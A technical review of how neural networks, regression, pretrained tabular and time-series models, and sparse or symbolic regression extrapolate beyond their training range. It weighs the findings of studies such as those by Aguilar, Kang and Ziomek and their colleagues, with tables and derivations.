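The colours of stained tissue slides vary between laboratories. Aguilar and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 to detect tumours in lymph-node images from three hospitals, then tested it on a fourth. Its AUC was 0.998 on new images from the training hospitals but 0.754 on images from the fourth.

The physics of dyes suggests a correction. Light fades exponentially as it passes through more dye, so the negative logarithm of brightness is a sum of the dyes' contributions:

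−log(brightness) = amount₁ × colour₁ + amount₂ × colour₂.

Macenko normalisation estimates the two dye colours in each image, keeps the amount of each dye, and redraws the image in the dye colours of a single training image. This reduced the distance between the average colour of the fourth hospital's images and that of the training images from 3.0 standard deviations to 0.4. The correction turned most of the extrapolation into interpolation, and the AUC rose to 0.984.

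| Treatment of the images | Accuracy, training hospitals | Accuracy, new hospital | AUC, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 68.2% | 0.754 |
| One fixed random colour change | 98.4% | 57.7% | 0.631 |
| Standardised colour channels | 97.8% | 94.1% | 0.987 |
| Macenko normalisation | 97.6% | 94.1% | 0.984 |
| Random colour changes in training | 96.8% | 91.4% | 0.969 |

The comparison treatments weaken the case that dye physics was responsible. Standardising the red, green and blue channels of each image, which requires no knowledge of dyes, worked just as well. Adjusting each image separately seems to be what matters, because applying the same colour change to every image made the results worse. Randomly varying the colours during training also recovered most of the loss, without any correction to the test images. The network can apparently learn to ignore colour if colour varies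 in the training data.

The two treatments that scored highest on the training hospitals scored lowest on the new one, so in-range accuracy would have been a very poor guide to performance there. Because the test used only one new hospital, the five training runs show how much the result depends on random starting weights, but not how much it would vary between hospitals.

### Tuning and knowledge of the answer

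Better tuning might have improved the networks in these studies. Aguilar and colleagues used one standard MLP for the planets and do not report trying other designs. The phase-transition researchers searched over 128 combinations of depth, width, activation function, learning rate and weight decay. But they excluded ReLU after a preliminary trial and chose among the remaining networks by validation error inside the training region, which may not favour the network that extrapolates best.

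They used a different criterion for the regression methods, the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data under a model before fitting, averaged over all the coefficients the model allows. It therefore penalises flexibility that isn't needed to explain the data. Because the regression methods and the networks were selected by different criteria, comparing their results can't show how much of the difference came from the type of model and how much from the way it was chosen.

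The scores also depend on choices about the data. For the superconductor, narrowing the range of electron energies from 0.10 to 0.08 electronvolts raised polynomial regression's mean squared error from 3.8% to 6.4% of the target's variance, and widening it to 0.12 lowered the error to 2.7%. The MLP's error on the original range was 11%, so neither change alone would have altered the ranking. For the planets, the normalised error gives most weight to the longest periods, so a different outer limit could change the scores considerably.

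Prior knowledge is the hardest influence to remove. For the polaron, the researchers fixed the polynomial's degree at four because they knew that the energy minimum moves smoothly away from zero momentum at the transition, and a quartic is the simplest symmetric polynomial whose minimum can do this. Someone who did not know about the transition would not have had this reason to choose a quartic, and could not have predicted the transition with a quadratic.

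The Gaussian process did not depend on that hint. Its kernel was selected using the training data, and its error on the polaron was 2.3%, against 3.5% for the quartic. Its success is better evidence than the quartic's that the training phase contained enough information to predict the other phase. Even so, the researchers chose which kernels could be combined, and Vargas-Hernández and colleagues had already shown that such combinations could extrapolate the same polaron model.

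## Evidence from pretrained models and image networks

All the networks tested so far learned only from the training data for their own task. A pretrained model has already learned from many other datasets, so it might continue a wave or a parabola correctly without anyone supplying a feature. Image and text networks are also much larger than those MLPs, and they tend to fail differently on unfamiliar inputs.

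### Frozen models for tables and time series

TabPFN is a pretrained model for tables. Given rows with known outputs and some new rows, it predicts the missing outputs without changing its weights. Google's TimesFM does the same for time series, forecasting the next values from past ones. Aguilar and colleagues tested both models on their sine and parabola tasks, where the MLP on raw inputs had out-of-range errors of 155.9% and 85.1%, respectively.

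| Target | Features and label | TabPFN | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | No transformation | 226.2% | 8.9% |
| Sine | sin x and cos x | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Parabola | No transformation | 80.3% | 77.7% |
| Parabola | x, with log y as the label | 85.2% | over 9,999% |
| Parabola | log x, with log y as the label | 85.4% | 28.3% |

When TabPFN received only x, it extrapolated sine worse than the MLP did, although its in-range error was 0.2%. Its extrapolation error exceeded 157%, the maximum for any constant prediction between −1 and 1, so it did not simply level off at a value from its training data. With sine and cosine columns, its error fell to 0.1%. The weights were identical in both runs, so the improvement came entirely from the columns, which reduced the task to interpolation, as they had for the MLP.

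Test inputs outside the training range stay outside it after taking logarithms, and TabPFN failed on them even though logarithms are the right features. On the parabola, its error was 1.3% within the training range and 85.4% outside it, while OLS on the same logarithms had an out-of-range error of 3.2%. Aguilar and colleagues explain that TabPFN keeps its predictions within the range of the training outputs. This is only roughly right, because the training outputs end near 4 and an error of 85.4% implies an average prediction of at least 6.0. The predictions are still far too low, since the target averages 41.3.

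TabPFN extrapolated better on the exoplanets, where it beat the MLP on eight of the nine sets of inputs. With log a and log M, its out-of-range error was 27.6%, compared with 60.9% for the MLP and 3.8% for OLS. Aguilar and colleagues say that TabPFN collapses on every set, but that is too strong for this one, where its predictions averaged at least 72% of the true mean period.

However, TabPFN's in-range error was no use for choosing the features. Distance and mass can each be supplied with or without a logarithm, and the in-range error was 4.3% or 4.4% for all four combinations. The out-of-range errors were 20.8%, 27.6%, 70.3% and 7,188%, and the features from Kepler's law had only the second-lowest. OLS had ranked the nine feature sets correctly from the nearby planets because it fits those planets visibly worse with the wrong features, while TabPFN is flexible enough to fit them well even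 with the wrong features.

### How TimesFM continued the wave

TimesFM received 128 values of a sine wave covering exactly one period, so the pattern had not yet repeated. It extrapolated the wave with an error of 8.9% without being given any features, which is the best evidence in these tests that pretraining can replace a hand-picked feature.

Aguilar and colleagues also gave TimesFM 128 values of the degree-9 Taylor polynomial, which is almost identical to sine over that period. The forecast was again close to a sine wave, differing from sine by 9.5% and from the polynomial, now the correct answer, by 99.8%. TimesFM therefore did not distinguish between the two functions and continued both as a wave, which was correct only for sine. Repeating the 128 values would also have produced a wave in both cases, so the test does not show whether TimesFM had learned anything specific about sine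 curves.

TimesFM's results with features need more careful interpretation because it does not take extra columns the way TabPFN does. In TimesFM's public code, the function that Aguilar and colleagues used fits a linear regression to the extra columns and combines it with the network's forecast. The errors are consistent with this. With x as the feature and log y as the label, both OLS and TimesFM predicted an exponential curve for data from x². Their errors were 13.5% and 20.6% respectively when measured against 4^(x−1), but above 9,999% against x². The drop from 77.7% to 28.3% with log x may therefore be due more to the attached regression than to pretraining.

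Aguilar and colleagues tested TimesFM-1.0-200M, an early version with 200 million weights, and do not say which version of TabPFN they tested. Later versions of either model may extrapolate differently. The tests also leave out language models that can write and run code, which could fit a log–log regression instead of predicting the values directly.

### Linear baselines for forecasting

Dakhmouche and Gorji write that simple linear models, or seasonal models that repeat the last cycle, outperform pretrained time-series models at long range. They cite Toner and colleagues (2025), who tested pretrained models on cloud computing data. Results from one field are weak evidence for such a general claim, but there is a mathematical reason to expect linear models to be strong competitors.

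A linear forecasting model usually takes recent values of the series as its features. For a sine wave sampled at steps of h,

sin(t + h) = 2 cos(h)·sin t − sin(t − h),

so each value is a fixed linear combination of the two before it. OLS can learn the coefficient 2 cos h from the data, and this coefficient contains the frequency. Nobody has to supply the period, as they do with sine and cosine features. For a parabola sampled at equal steps,

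next value = 3 × (latest value) − 3 × (the one before) + (the one before that).

A regression on three past values can therefore continue either a wave or a parabola exactly if there is no noise. The modeller does not have to decide beforehand which one the series is, but must assume that the same coefficients will apply in future.

Noise weakens this method considerably. With 128 samples per period, consecutive values of a sine wave lie almost on a straight line, so the combination (next value) − 2 × (latest value) + (the one before) never exceeds 0.0024 in size. Independent noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 in each value gives that combination a standard deviation of 0.0024. This makes the frequency estimate poor, and the error in each forecast carries over to the next. Using more past values, or values further apart, reduces the problem.

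### Position encodings with the right period

A sequence model needs features for position as well as content. A position encoding is a list of numbers that represents where a token, or element, is in the sequence. If a test sequence is longer than any in training, its later positions are outside the training range.

Aguilar and colleagues designed a task with random tokens, in which the correct label at position t depends only on the remainder when t is divided by a period P. A fixed random table assigns one of 256 labels to each remainder, so random guessing is wrong 99.6% of the time. Training sequences covered four periods and the test covered the next two, with P between 64 and 512. The models were small and trained from scratch, so the experiment tests features across architectures, not pretraining.

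One architecture was a Transformer, which compares tokens directly. The other two, Mamba and S4D, read a sequence in order and keep a running internal state. The table gives the lowest and highest out-of-range errors across four values of P, with each error averaged over three seeds.

| Position encoding | Transformer | Mamba | S4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine and cosine with period P | 0.0–0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
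| Standard sinusoidal | 98.4–99.3% | 98.3–99.0% | 97.9–99.4% |
| Learned separately for each position | 97.7–99.4% | 96.4–99.5% | 98.4–99.4% |
| Four learned frequencies | 33–67% | 66–100% | 7–60% |
| None | 98.4–99.5% | 97.9–99.1% | 22–83% |

With the exact period, every new position has the same encoding as some training position. The surrounding tokens and the internal state can still differ, so this does not guarantee success, but all three architectures succeeded.

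Periodic features are not enough without the right period. Standard sinusoidal encoding also consists of sines and cosines, but after reaching zero error in range, it stayed near chance out of range. In these models it uses 128 fixed wavelengths, each about 7% longer than the last, so in general none of them equals P. Most are also too long to repeat during training (for P = 64, 76 of the 128 are longer than the 256 training positions), so at new positions the encoding contains combinations of values that did not occur in training.

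The models with learned frequencies could in principle have found the period. The Transformer's error at P = 64 averaged 66.7% with a standard deviation of 47.1 points, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give. Gradient descent evidently finds the period from some random starts but not others.

Some architectures can learn the period without being given it, which weakens the conclusion that someone has to supply it. In an additional run at P = 512, S4D with no added encoding and an internal state of size 16 had zero error both in and out of range. The error rose to 81.5% with size 64 and 98.9% with size 256, so small changes in an architecture's settings may prevent it from learning the period.

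### Unfamiliar images and text

Image classifiers often seem to become less certain on unfamiliar inputs instead of producing extreme values. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that this is part of a general pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, the outputs move towards the constant output that minimises the training loss, which is the average training label for squared error and the share of each class in the training data for a classifier.

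They tested the idea on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches of objects that the network had seen only in photographs, blurred faces, and skin images of patients from other countries. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. Its average score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if it separates them perfectly. They then measured how far the network's outputs were from the best constant. The outputs were generally closer to that constant when the classifier's score was higher, under three loss functions.

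The evidence is stronger for images than for text. Kang and colleagues kept only the new Amazon reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. A model tends to be less confident about its mistakes even on familiar inputs, and lower confidence by itself usually brings the output closer to the class shares. The Amazon dataset is also the only one on which they tested a transformer.

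Kang and colleagues argue that the outputs approach the best constant rather than simply shrinking towards zero, which would also make a classifier less certain. In networks that predict both a mean and a variance, they found that the predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, as it should if the outputs approach that constant.

### Shrinking signals and dominant biases

In their explanation, each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs φ by a weight matrix W and then adds biases. After training, W produces large outputs for only a few directions of φ, and for familiar inputs φ lies mostly along those directions. For unfamiliar inputs, more of φ lies in other directions, so Wφ is smaller. This shrinkage builds up from layer to layer until the biases, which are the same for every input, determine most of the output.

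Kang and colleagues measured these steps on rotated handwritten digits and small photographs with added noise. In the later layers, Wφ shrank as the rotation or noise increased. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, so that only the biases and the remaining layers contributed, the output was close to the best constant. The shrinkage also appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

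It is less clear why the biases should add up to the best constant. Kang and colleagues prove that in a two-class ReLU network with a bias only in the last layer, the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples that the network classifies with the smallest margin. This approximates the best constant if those examples have the same balance of classes as the whole training set, which the proof does not establish.

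A formula by Pedro Domingos gives another way to see why the output should approach some constant. It expresses the change in the prediction at x during training as a sum over the training examples. Each term combines the network's errors on one example with the similarity between that example and x. As in the neural tangent kernel, this similarity is calculated from the output's derivatives at the two points. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to the optimisers that practitioners use.

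The derivative with respect to a bias added directly to the output is 1 for every input. If an unfamiliar input has nothing else in common with the training examples, its similarity to each of them is 1, and training shifts its prediction by exactly as much as it shifts this bias. All such inputs receive the same shift, but the formula does not guarantee that the result is the best constant. Guo and colleagues also report that gaps in the rank of these derivatives, roughly the number of independent directions they span, can reveal when extrapolation fails.

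### Exceptions, and a use for the pattern

Kang and colleagues describe two cases in which outputs moved away from the best constant. In the first, they altered handwritten digits slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss. These adversarial inputs produced larger internal signals than ordinary digits, perhaps because the alteration aligned the inputs with the weights.

The other exception was a network that estimates age from faces. Blurring the faces moved its outputs towards the best constant, but adding random bright and dark pixels raised the predicted ages, moving them further from that constant. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore still contain a strong version of a familiar cue, and it is hard to predict which ones will.

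When the pattern does hold, a designer can choose a loss function whose best constant output leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct classification, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant output leads to abstaining. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, whereas standard classifiers almost never abstained. On the most unfamiliar images, the reward-predicting networks also received considerably higher rewards.

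### Reconciling constants with linear growth

These results seem to conflict with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, under which the predictions of a ReLU network become linear far from the data and usually keep growing. But the two findings concern different ways of leaving the training range. The theorem describes moving ever further in one direction, as when someone multiplies every pixel value by a larger and larger number. A ReLU network without biases satisfies

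f(tx) = t·f(x)

for every positive t, so multiplying an image by ten multiplies the output by ten. A sketch or a blurred face differs from the training images mainly in its pattern and much less in its overall size. The theory of Kang and colleagues likewise covers only inputs with a length of at most 1.

Both can therefore be true of the same network. Suppose the output has a slope of only 0.01 along some unfamiliar direction. An input of length 1 in that direction changes the output by 0.01, so the output stays close to a constant, but an input of length 1,000 changes it by 10.

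With a single input, a large x is a stronger version of a familiar signal rather than a signal in an unfamiliar direction. There is therefore no reason for the signal to shrink when a network trained between 1 and 2 is tested at x = 10. The earlier parabola tests are consistent with this. The sigmoid network of Rocha and colleagues, trained on x² between −3 and 3, levelled off near 20 and 23, well above the average training label of about 3. TabPFN's predictions on the other parabola averaged at least 6.0, compared with an average label of 2.3. Levelling off because of saturation is thus a different process from returning to the best constant. Always predicting the constant 2.3 would not have helped on the parabola used to test TabPFN either, since its error there is 94.4%.

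Ziomek and colleagues suggest a further reason, based on their theory of infinitely wide networks. When the input has very many dimensions, the kernel of a ReLU network is nearly constant for inputs of moderate length, and most of that region contains no training data. Their proof that predictions can grow without limit also uses training inputs that are all less than 90 degrees apart, which they expect to be rare in high dimensions. This second point depends on how the data is preprocessed. Raw pixel values are never negative, so the angle between two raw images is never more than 90 degrees. Subtracting the average pixel value, as is common, allows larger angles.

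### Layer normalisation on proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single layer normalisation keeps the average prediction of an infinitely wide network bounded. They then tested whether layer normalisation makes ordinary networks more accurate on real data, starting with a table of 45,730 protein structures. The networks predicted how far the atoms of two structures are from matching, using nine physical and chemical properties as inputs. They trained on structures with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units.

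The scores are R² values, which are 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the test targets. XGBoost is a widely used method that sums the outputs of many decision trees.

| Model | In range | Out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation at every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation at the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation at the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
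| No normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Going from 0.31 to 0.50 cuts the mean squared error on large structures by 28%. The position of the normalisation made no difference. The network without normalisation produced more extreme predictions, and its errors grew faster with surface area. This fits the theory, but bounded predictions cannot be the whole explanation, because XGBoost's predictions are also bounded (its trees can output only a limited set of values) and it did worst out of range. The comparison did not include linear regression, so it does not show whether a simple trend in well-chosen features would have beaten all five models.

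The second test was to estimate people's ages from photographs. Ziomek and colleagues used a pretrained image network with frozen weights to extract features and trained two further layers on top. The training faces had the ethnicity labels White, Black, Asian or Indian, and the test faces had the dataset's remaining label, Others. Over 250 random starts, R² on the test faces averaged 0.47 with normalisation at the first added layer only and 0.42 with it at both. It was lower with normalisation only at the second layer, and lowest with none. On new faces from the four training groups, all the versions performed about equally well, with an R² of 0.68 for normalisation at the first added layer only and 0.66 for normalisation at both.

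This is a milder kind of extrapolation than the protein test. The new faces come from a different group of people, but there is no evidence that their features or ages fall outside the training range. The fall in R² from 0.68 to 0.47 may also be partly due to a narrower spread of ages in the new group, because the same errors give a lower R² when the true ages vary less.

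## When the linear model fails too, and how to check a choice of features

When a tanh network levels off outside the training range, its predictions can be badly wrong but stay bounded. Predictions from linear regression on unsuitable features can grow without limit, and their errors can be hundreds of times larger than the network's.

### Features that suit a different function

Aguilar and colleagues used SINDy, the sparse regression method, to fit powers of x up to the ninth, five of which it kept, to 128 noise-free values of sine between −π and π. The error was 0.0% in that range but exceeded 9,999% between π and 3π, so the average error there was at least a hundred times the average size of sine. The MLP trained on raw x had an error of 155.9% on the same interval.

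A wrong label map can cause even larger errors. An OLS regression of log y on x, for data from x², fitted a curve close to 4^(x−1). Over the test interval from 2 to 10, that exponential averages about 23,600 and the parabola 41.3, which implies an error of about 57,000%. An MLP with the same input and label had an error of 78.5%. The in-range error was some warning here, though not for sine. It was 3.2% for this regression, compared with 1.0% for the correct one on log x.

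Normalised error makes the opposite mistake look much milder than it may be. A power law fitted to data from 4^(x−1) had an out-of-range error of 99.8%, because its predictions were far too low and a prediction between zero and the correct value can never be wrong by more than 100% of that value. But at x = 10, a power law close to x² is too small by a factor of about 2,600, which could matter just as much as being too large by that factor.

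### A frequency that is 10% off

Features can also be nearly right. To study this, Aguilar and colleagues built a benchmark on a torus, the surface that results when every input is an angle. It has d inputs, and the target repeats whenever any of them grows by 2π. Training inputs lie between 0 and 2π, and test inputs are the same kind of points with 2π added to every coordinate. The main target is

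0.65 × (average of the sines of the inputs) + 0.35 × (product of the sines).

The exact feature map supplies the sine and cosine of each input. The benchmark used only MLPs, again with five tanh layers, so it tests the features and not OLS.

With two inputs and 4,096 training points, they replaced sin x and cos x by sin ωx and cos ωx. The table gives root-mean-square errors, averaged over three seeds. Always predicting the target's mean would give an error of 0.369.

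| Frequency ω | In range | Out of range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.258 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.130 |
| 0.98 | 0.006 | 0.052 |
| 1.00 (exact) | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 1.02 | 0.010 | 0.054 |
| 1.05 | 0.028 | 0.144 |
| 1.10 | 0.071 | 0.298 |
| Raw inputs | 0.012 | 0.554 |

A frequency 10% too low raised the out-of-range error about 33-fold, yet the in-range error was lower than with the exact features. This in-range difference is within the variation between seeds, so the wrong frequency probably fits only as well as the exact one, not better. In-range error therefore can't be used to detect the mistake.

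A frequency 10% too high is easier to detect, because it raised the in-range error to 0.071. With ω = 1.1, the features go around the circle 1.1 times over the training range, so some pairs of training inputs have identical features but different targets, and no network can fit both. With ω = 0.9, the features cover only nine tenths of the circle, so no two training inputs have identical features and a flexible network can fit them all.

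Outside the training range, the network with ω = 0.9 repeats every 2π/0.9, or 6.98, instead of the target's 6.28. One period past the range, its predictions lag the target by 0.70, about a ninth of a period. That lag alone would produce an error of 0.27, close to the measured 0.258. Aguilar and colleagues describe the effect of a wrong frequency as graceful, but their test stops after one period. The lag grows by another 0.70 with each further period, so after four or five periods the predictions are half a period out of step.

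Random noise in the features caused smaller problems and was easy to detect. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, gave an error of 0.043 in range and 0.042 out of range.

### Correct features for some inputs only

In an experiment with four inputs, Aguilar and colleagues gave the network the exact sine and cosine for some inputs and the raw values for the rest. Always predicting the mean gives a score of 0.246 in this experiment.

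| Inputs with exact features | In range | Out of range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.353 |
| One | 0.016 | 0.503 |
| Two | 0.013 | 0.599 |
| Three | 0.019 | 0.535 |
| All four | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Correct features for only one, two or three of the four inputs gave worse results than none. Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to the product of all four inputs in the target. That can only be part of the reason, because the product accounts for about 13% of the target's variance, and a model that omitted it but got everything else right would have an error of only 0.09. The raw inputs must therefore also have disturbed the network's predictions of the simple sum, which is possible because every hidden layer mixes all the inputs. In a linear regression without products, by contrast, each feature contributes separately, so once the coefficients are fixed, a wrong feature for one input doesn't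 change the contributions of the others.

### Interactions and the number of training points

A model can have exact features for every input and still fail if it cannot combine them as the target does. For example, OLS on sines and cosines of individual inputs cannot represent a product of sines of different inputs. An MLP can learn such products, but it may need very many examples.

Aguilar and colleagues tested this with targets that were sums of products of q sines, with one product for every choice of q inputs. With four inputs and 256 training points, the out-of-range R² was 1.00 for q = 1, 0.99 for q = 2 and q = 3, and 0.67 for q = 4. The same network reached 0.99 for q = 4 with 625 training points, so the drop came from too little data, not from limited model capacity as they interpret it. R² was also almost the same inside and outside the training range, although they describe the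 out-of-range fit as collapsing even when the in-range fit is nearly perfect. The exact features turn the test into interpolation, so a failure to learn the product also appears inside the training range.

The table gives out-of-range R² on the hardest target, in which all the inputs interact, for different numbers of training points (in brackets).

| Inputs d | 3^d points | 4^d points | 5^d points |
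|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.78 (81) | 0.66 (256) | 0.99 (625) |
| 6 | −0.79 (729) | 0.70 (4,096) | 0.99 (15,625) |
| 8 | −0.67 (6,561) | 0.86 (65,536) | not tested |

Aguilar and colleagues conclude that the required coverage grows roughly as 4^d, which would be nearly 17 million points at twelve inputs. With 4^d points, the network's R² is still well below 0.95 in all three cases, so its predictions are only starting to be useful.

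The rule also applies only when all the inputs interact strongly. In another test on the main target, with twelve inputs, the network had an error of 0.008 after training on 4,096 (2^12) points, because the product of twelve sines is so small that missing it barely raises the error.

The amount of data OLS needs grows similarly if the modeller doesn't know which inputs interact. Taking one of 1, sin x and cos x for each input and multiplying them together gives 3^d possible features, or 6,561 for eight inputs. Without noise, OLS could in principle find all their coefficients from 3^d points, but the MLP did worse than predicting the mean with that many. If the modeller knows that at most two inputs interact at a time, 129 features are enough for eight inputs. Knowledge about interactions can save far more data than a better algorithm.

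### What noise does

Aguilar and colleagues added noise to the training labels in a test with four inputs and 4,096 training points. Models did better with exact features than with raw inputs at every noise level. The table also includes calculated errors for OLS with single sines and cosines (9 coefficients) and with all their products (81 coefficients).

| Noise level | MLP, raw | MLP, exact features | OLS, 9 coefficients | OLS, 81 coefficients |
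|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.361 | 0.009 | 0.088 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.354 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.014 |
| 0.3 | 0.575 | 0.407 | 0.089 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 1.829 | 1.365 | 0.099 | 0.141 |

At a noise level of 0.3, the MLP with exact features was already worse than predicting the mean, which scores 0.246. The MLP has enough weights to fit the noise, and training for 3,000 passes without early stopping lets it do so. It still did better than the network on raw inputs, but that advantage is of little use at this noise level.

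The small regression omits the product, so even without noise its error is 0.088, about ten times the MLP's. As the noise grows, having few coefficients becomes more important than including the right product. At a noise level of 1, the small regression, with nine coefficients, would beat the complete one, with 81.

### Why polynomials can succeed past a phase boundary

Polynomials failed completely on sine, but they beat the MLP on four of five physical systems in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*. Distance alone does not explain the difference, because the test region extends one training width past the data both for sine and for the magnet in that study.

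The targets differ in how much they change over that distance. With temperature, the magnet's free energy curves gently and the mixture's follows a straight line, while sine completes another full wave. Sine's Taylor polynomial would need degree 25 to keep the error below 0.02 out to 3π. But a polynomial of degree 25 can stay within 10^(−16) of zero between −π and π and still reach nearly 700 at 3π. Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic are about 10^(−16), so even noise-free data could not reliably determine such a polynomial.

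Polynomials also do well on sine closer to the training data. The degree-9 Taylor polynomial is off by 0.09 at x = 4 and by 1.05 at x = 5, compared with 796 at x = 3π. A network that levels off between −1 and 1 is never wrong by more than 2. The polynomial is therefore better just past π, the edge of the training range, but much worse further out.

In the phase-transition study, the polynomials' errors also grew as a power of the distance from the training range. The results therefore support using polynomials to extrapolate smooth quantities over about one training width, but not over ten.

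### Validation just outside the training range

Error within the training range may not reveal a wrong choice of features, so Aguilar and colleagues tried validating on a strip just beyond the training data. In their cross-validation test, training inputs ran from −π to 0, and cross-validation chose sine and cosine from four candidate sets of features for fitting sine in 81.3% of trials. For the new test, they fitted the same four candidates on the training data and scored each on 100 new observations between 0 and π. This method selected sine and cosine in all 300 trials. The result held for noise levels from 0.001 to 1.

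That strip was as wide as the training range itself. To find out how narrow it could be, suppose two candidates differ by at most ε on the training range, in root mean square, and that beyond the edge b their difference grows at a rate of at least r. At a distance u past the edge, they then differ by at least ru. Averaging the square of this difference over a strip of width δ gives

(1/δ) ∫₀^δ r²u² du = r²δ²/3.

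The root-mean-square difference in the strip is therefore at least rδ/√3. It is sure to reach ε if

δ ≥ √3·ε/r.

At this minimum width, an observation in the strip is guaranteed only to be about as informative as one from the most informative training range that ε allows. If ε was too small for the training data to distinguish the two functions, the same number of equally noisy observations in the strip may not distinguish them either. Detection again depends on the ratio t, which is now √n·(difference in the strip)/σ, where n is the number of observations in the strip. If the two functions are known exactly, the best test succeeds with probability Φ(t/2).

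In the sine experiment, the formula gave a minimum width of 0.017. The table shows how often, at a noise level of 0.01, strips of different widths led to choosing the candidate with the lowest out-of-range error.

| Strip width | Share of training width | 10 observations | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 57% | 66% |
| 0.08 | 2.5% | 65% | 78% |
| 0.16 | 5% | 77% | 90% |
| 0.32 | 10% | 91% | 97% |
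| 0.64 | 20% | 99% | 99% |
| 1.28 | 41% | 100% | 100% |

Near the theoretical minimum, the strip did worse than cross-validation. It needed about 5% of the training width to do better, and 20% to be almost always right. I tested 144 combinations of width, sample size and noise. The strip beat cross-validation in all 71 with t of at least 6, but in only 4 of the other 73. An ideal test between two known functions would need a t of only 1.8 to match cross-validation, but here the candidates were four fitted curves, which had errors of their own.

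A strip can greatly reduce the number of observations needed. At a noise level of 0.1, 100 observations spread over a strip 0.75 wide just past π would distinguish sine from its degree-9 Taylor polynomial as reliably as 42,000 observations between −π and π.

How hard this check is depends on whether anyone can take measurements beyond the training range. A laboratory may only have to raise a temperature slightly, whereas a forecaster has to wait. When no new data are available, a modeller can hold back the outermost part of the existing data, fit the candidate features to the rest, choose those that best predict the held-back part, and then refit on everything. The first fit then covers a shorter range, and the test doesn't reach as far out as new data would. Neither version of the check can rule out a change further away.

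Choosing between candidates is easier than predicting the size of the error. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions* estimated the error on the magnet from labelled points drawn at random from the test region. With twenty points, the estimate was less than half the true error more often than not, and removing this bias took several hundred points.

### How SINDy finds terms

Both kinds of validation compare features that someone has already proposed, whereas SINDy selects its own terms from a library. Its original purpose was to find the equations of changing systems, where the label is a rate of change. If only the quantities themselves are available, the modeller first estimates their rates from the differences between successive measurements. The algorithm then works as follows:

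1. Calculate every library term at every data point.
2. Fit all the coefficients by least squares.
3. Set every coefficient smaller than a chosen threshold to zero.
4. Refit the remaining terms, and repeat until no more terms drop out.

For the two reacting substances from the controlled experiments, a library of all terms up to degree two contains 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The correct equation for the first substance is 0.5 − 0.1x₁ − x₁x₂. SINDy, given only the raw concentrations and this library, kept three terms and extrapolated almost perfectly. The modeller only had to include the product x₁x₂ among the candidates, without knowing that it mattered.

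The threshold is another assumption. A value of 0.05, which Aguilar and colleagues used in several other tests, would keep all three terms here but delete a term whose true coefficient is 0.04. Changing an input's units changes its coefficient and can therefore change which terms are kept.

A larger library can also make extrapolation worse, as it did for some of the exoplanet inputs. With log a as the only input, SINDy kept three terms and matched the in-range error of OLS, but its out-of-range error was 107.9%, compared with 21.2% for OLS.

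### The residual diagnostic and its blind spot

Aguilar and colleagues also use SINDy to judge feature maps. For each map, they fit a sparse equation on the training range, then measure its squared error outside that range, normalised by the size of the target. An error close to zero indicates that a few terms in those features describe the target in both regions.

They tried this on 35 combinations of a function and a feature map, most of them with polynomial terms up to degree two in the transformed features. The residual completely separated the 12 correct maps from the 23 wrong ones. It was at most 0.00004 for every correct map and at least 0.096 for every wrong one. The rank correlation between the residual and whether the map was wrong was 0.82, which understates how well the method worked, because a rank correlation with a yes-or-no label cannot reach 1 and 0.82 is about the highest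 possible value for this split.

The separation was smaller on real data. For the exoplanets, the residual was 0.012 with the features from Kepler's law and 0.037 with log a and the logarithm of the star's temperature.

The diagnostic needs labels from outside the training range, so it is a form of out-of-range validation. Its success is unsurprising because the diagnostic measures extrapolation error, and the researchers define a correct map as one that should extrapolate.

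The check is less informative when the library cannot express the function. For tanh(5 sin x cos 2x), the residuals ranged from 0.19 to 1.0, which correctly indicates that none of the tested libraries fits it exactly. But Aguilar and colleagues warn that the check cannot rank the feature maps in this case. A low ranking could be misleading, since periodic features might still let an MLP extrapolate this function by interpolation.

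The diagnostic can also reject features that would work. A library of degree two in sin x and cos x contains the rate of change of sin 2x, which is 2(cos²x − sin²x). SINDy still left a residual of 0.096 in this case, and the researchers had labelled the map as wrong.

### Symbolic regression

SINDy can only add up terms from its list, so it cannot adjust the ω in sin ωx unless the list includes sin ωx for many values of ω. Symbolic regression searches over formulas. The modeller chooses the operations and functions, such as addition, multiplication, sine and logarithm, and the program combines them with inputs and constants.

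One common method, genetic programming, begins with a population of random formulas. It adjusts their constants and scores each formula on its length and its fit to the data. It then changes parts of the better formulas, or swaps parts between them, and repeats the process. It usually returns the best formula found at each length, and the user picks one. Rocha and colleagues note that such programs still miss many known equations, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length.

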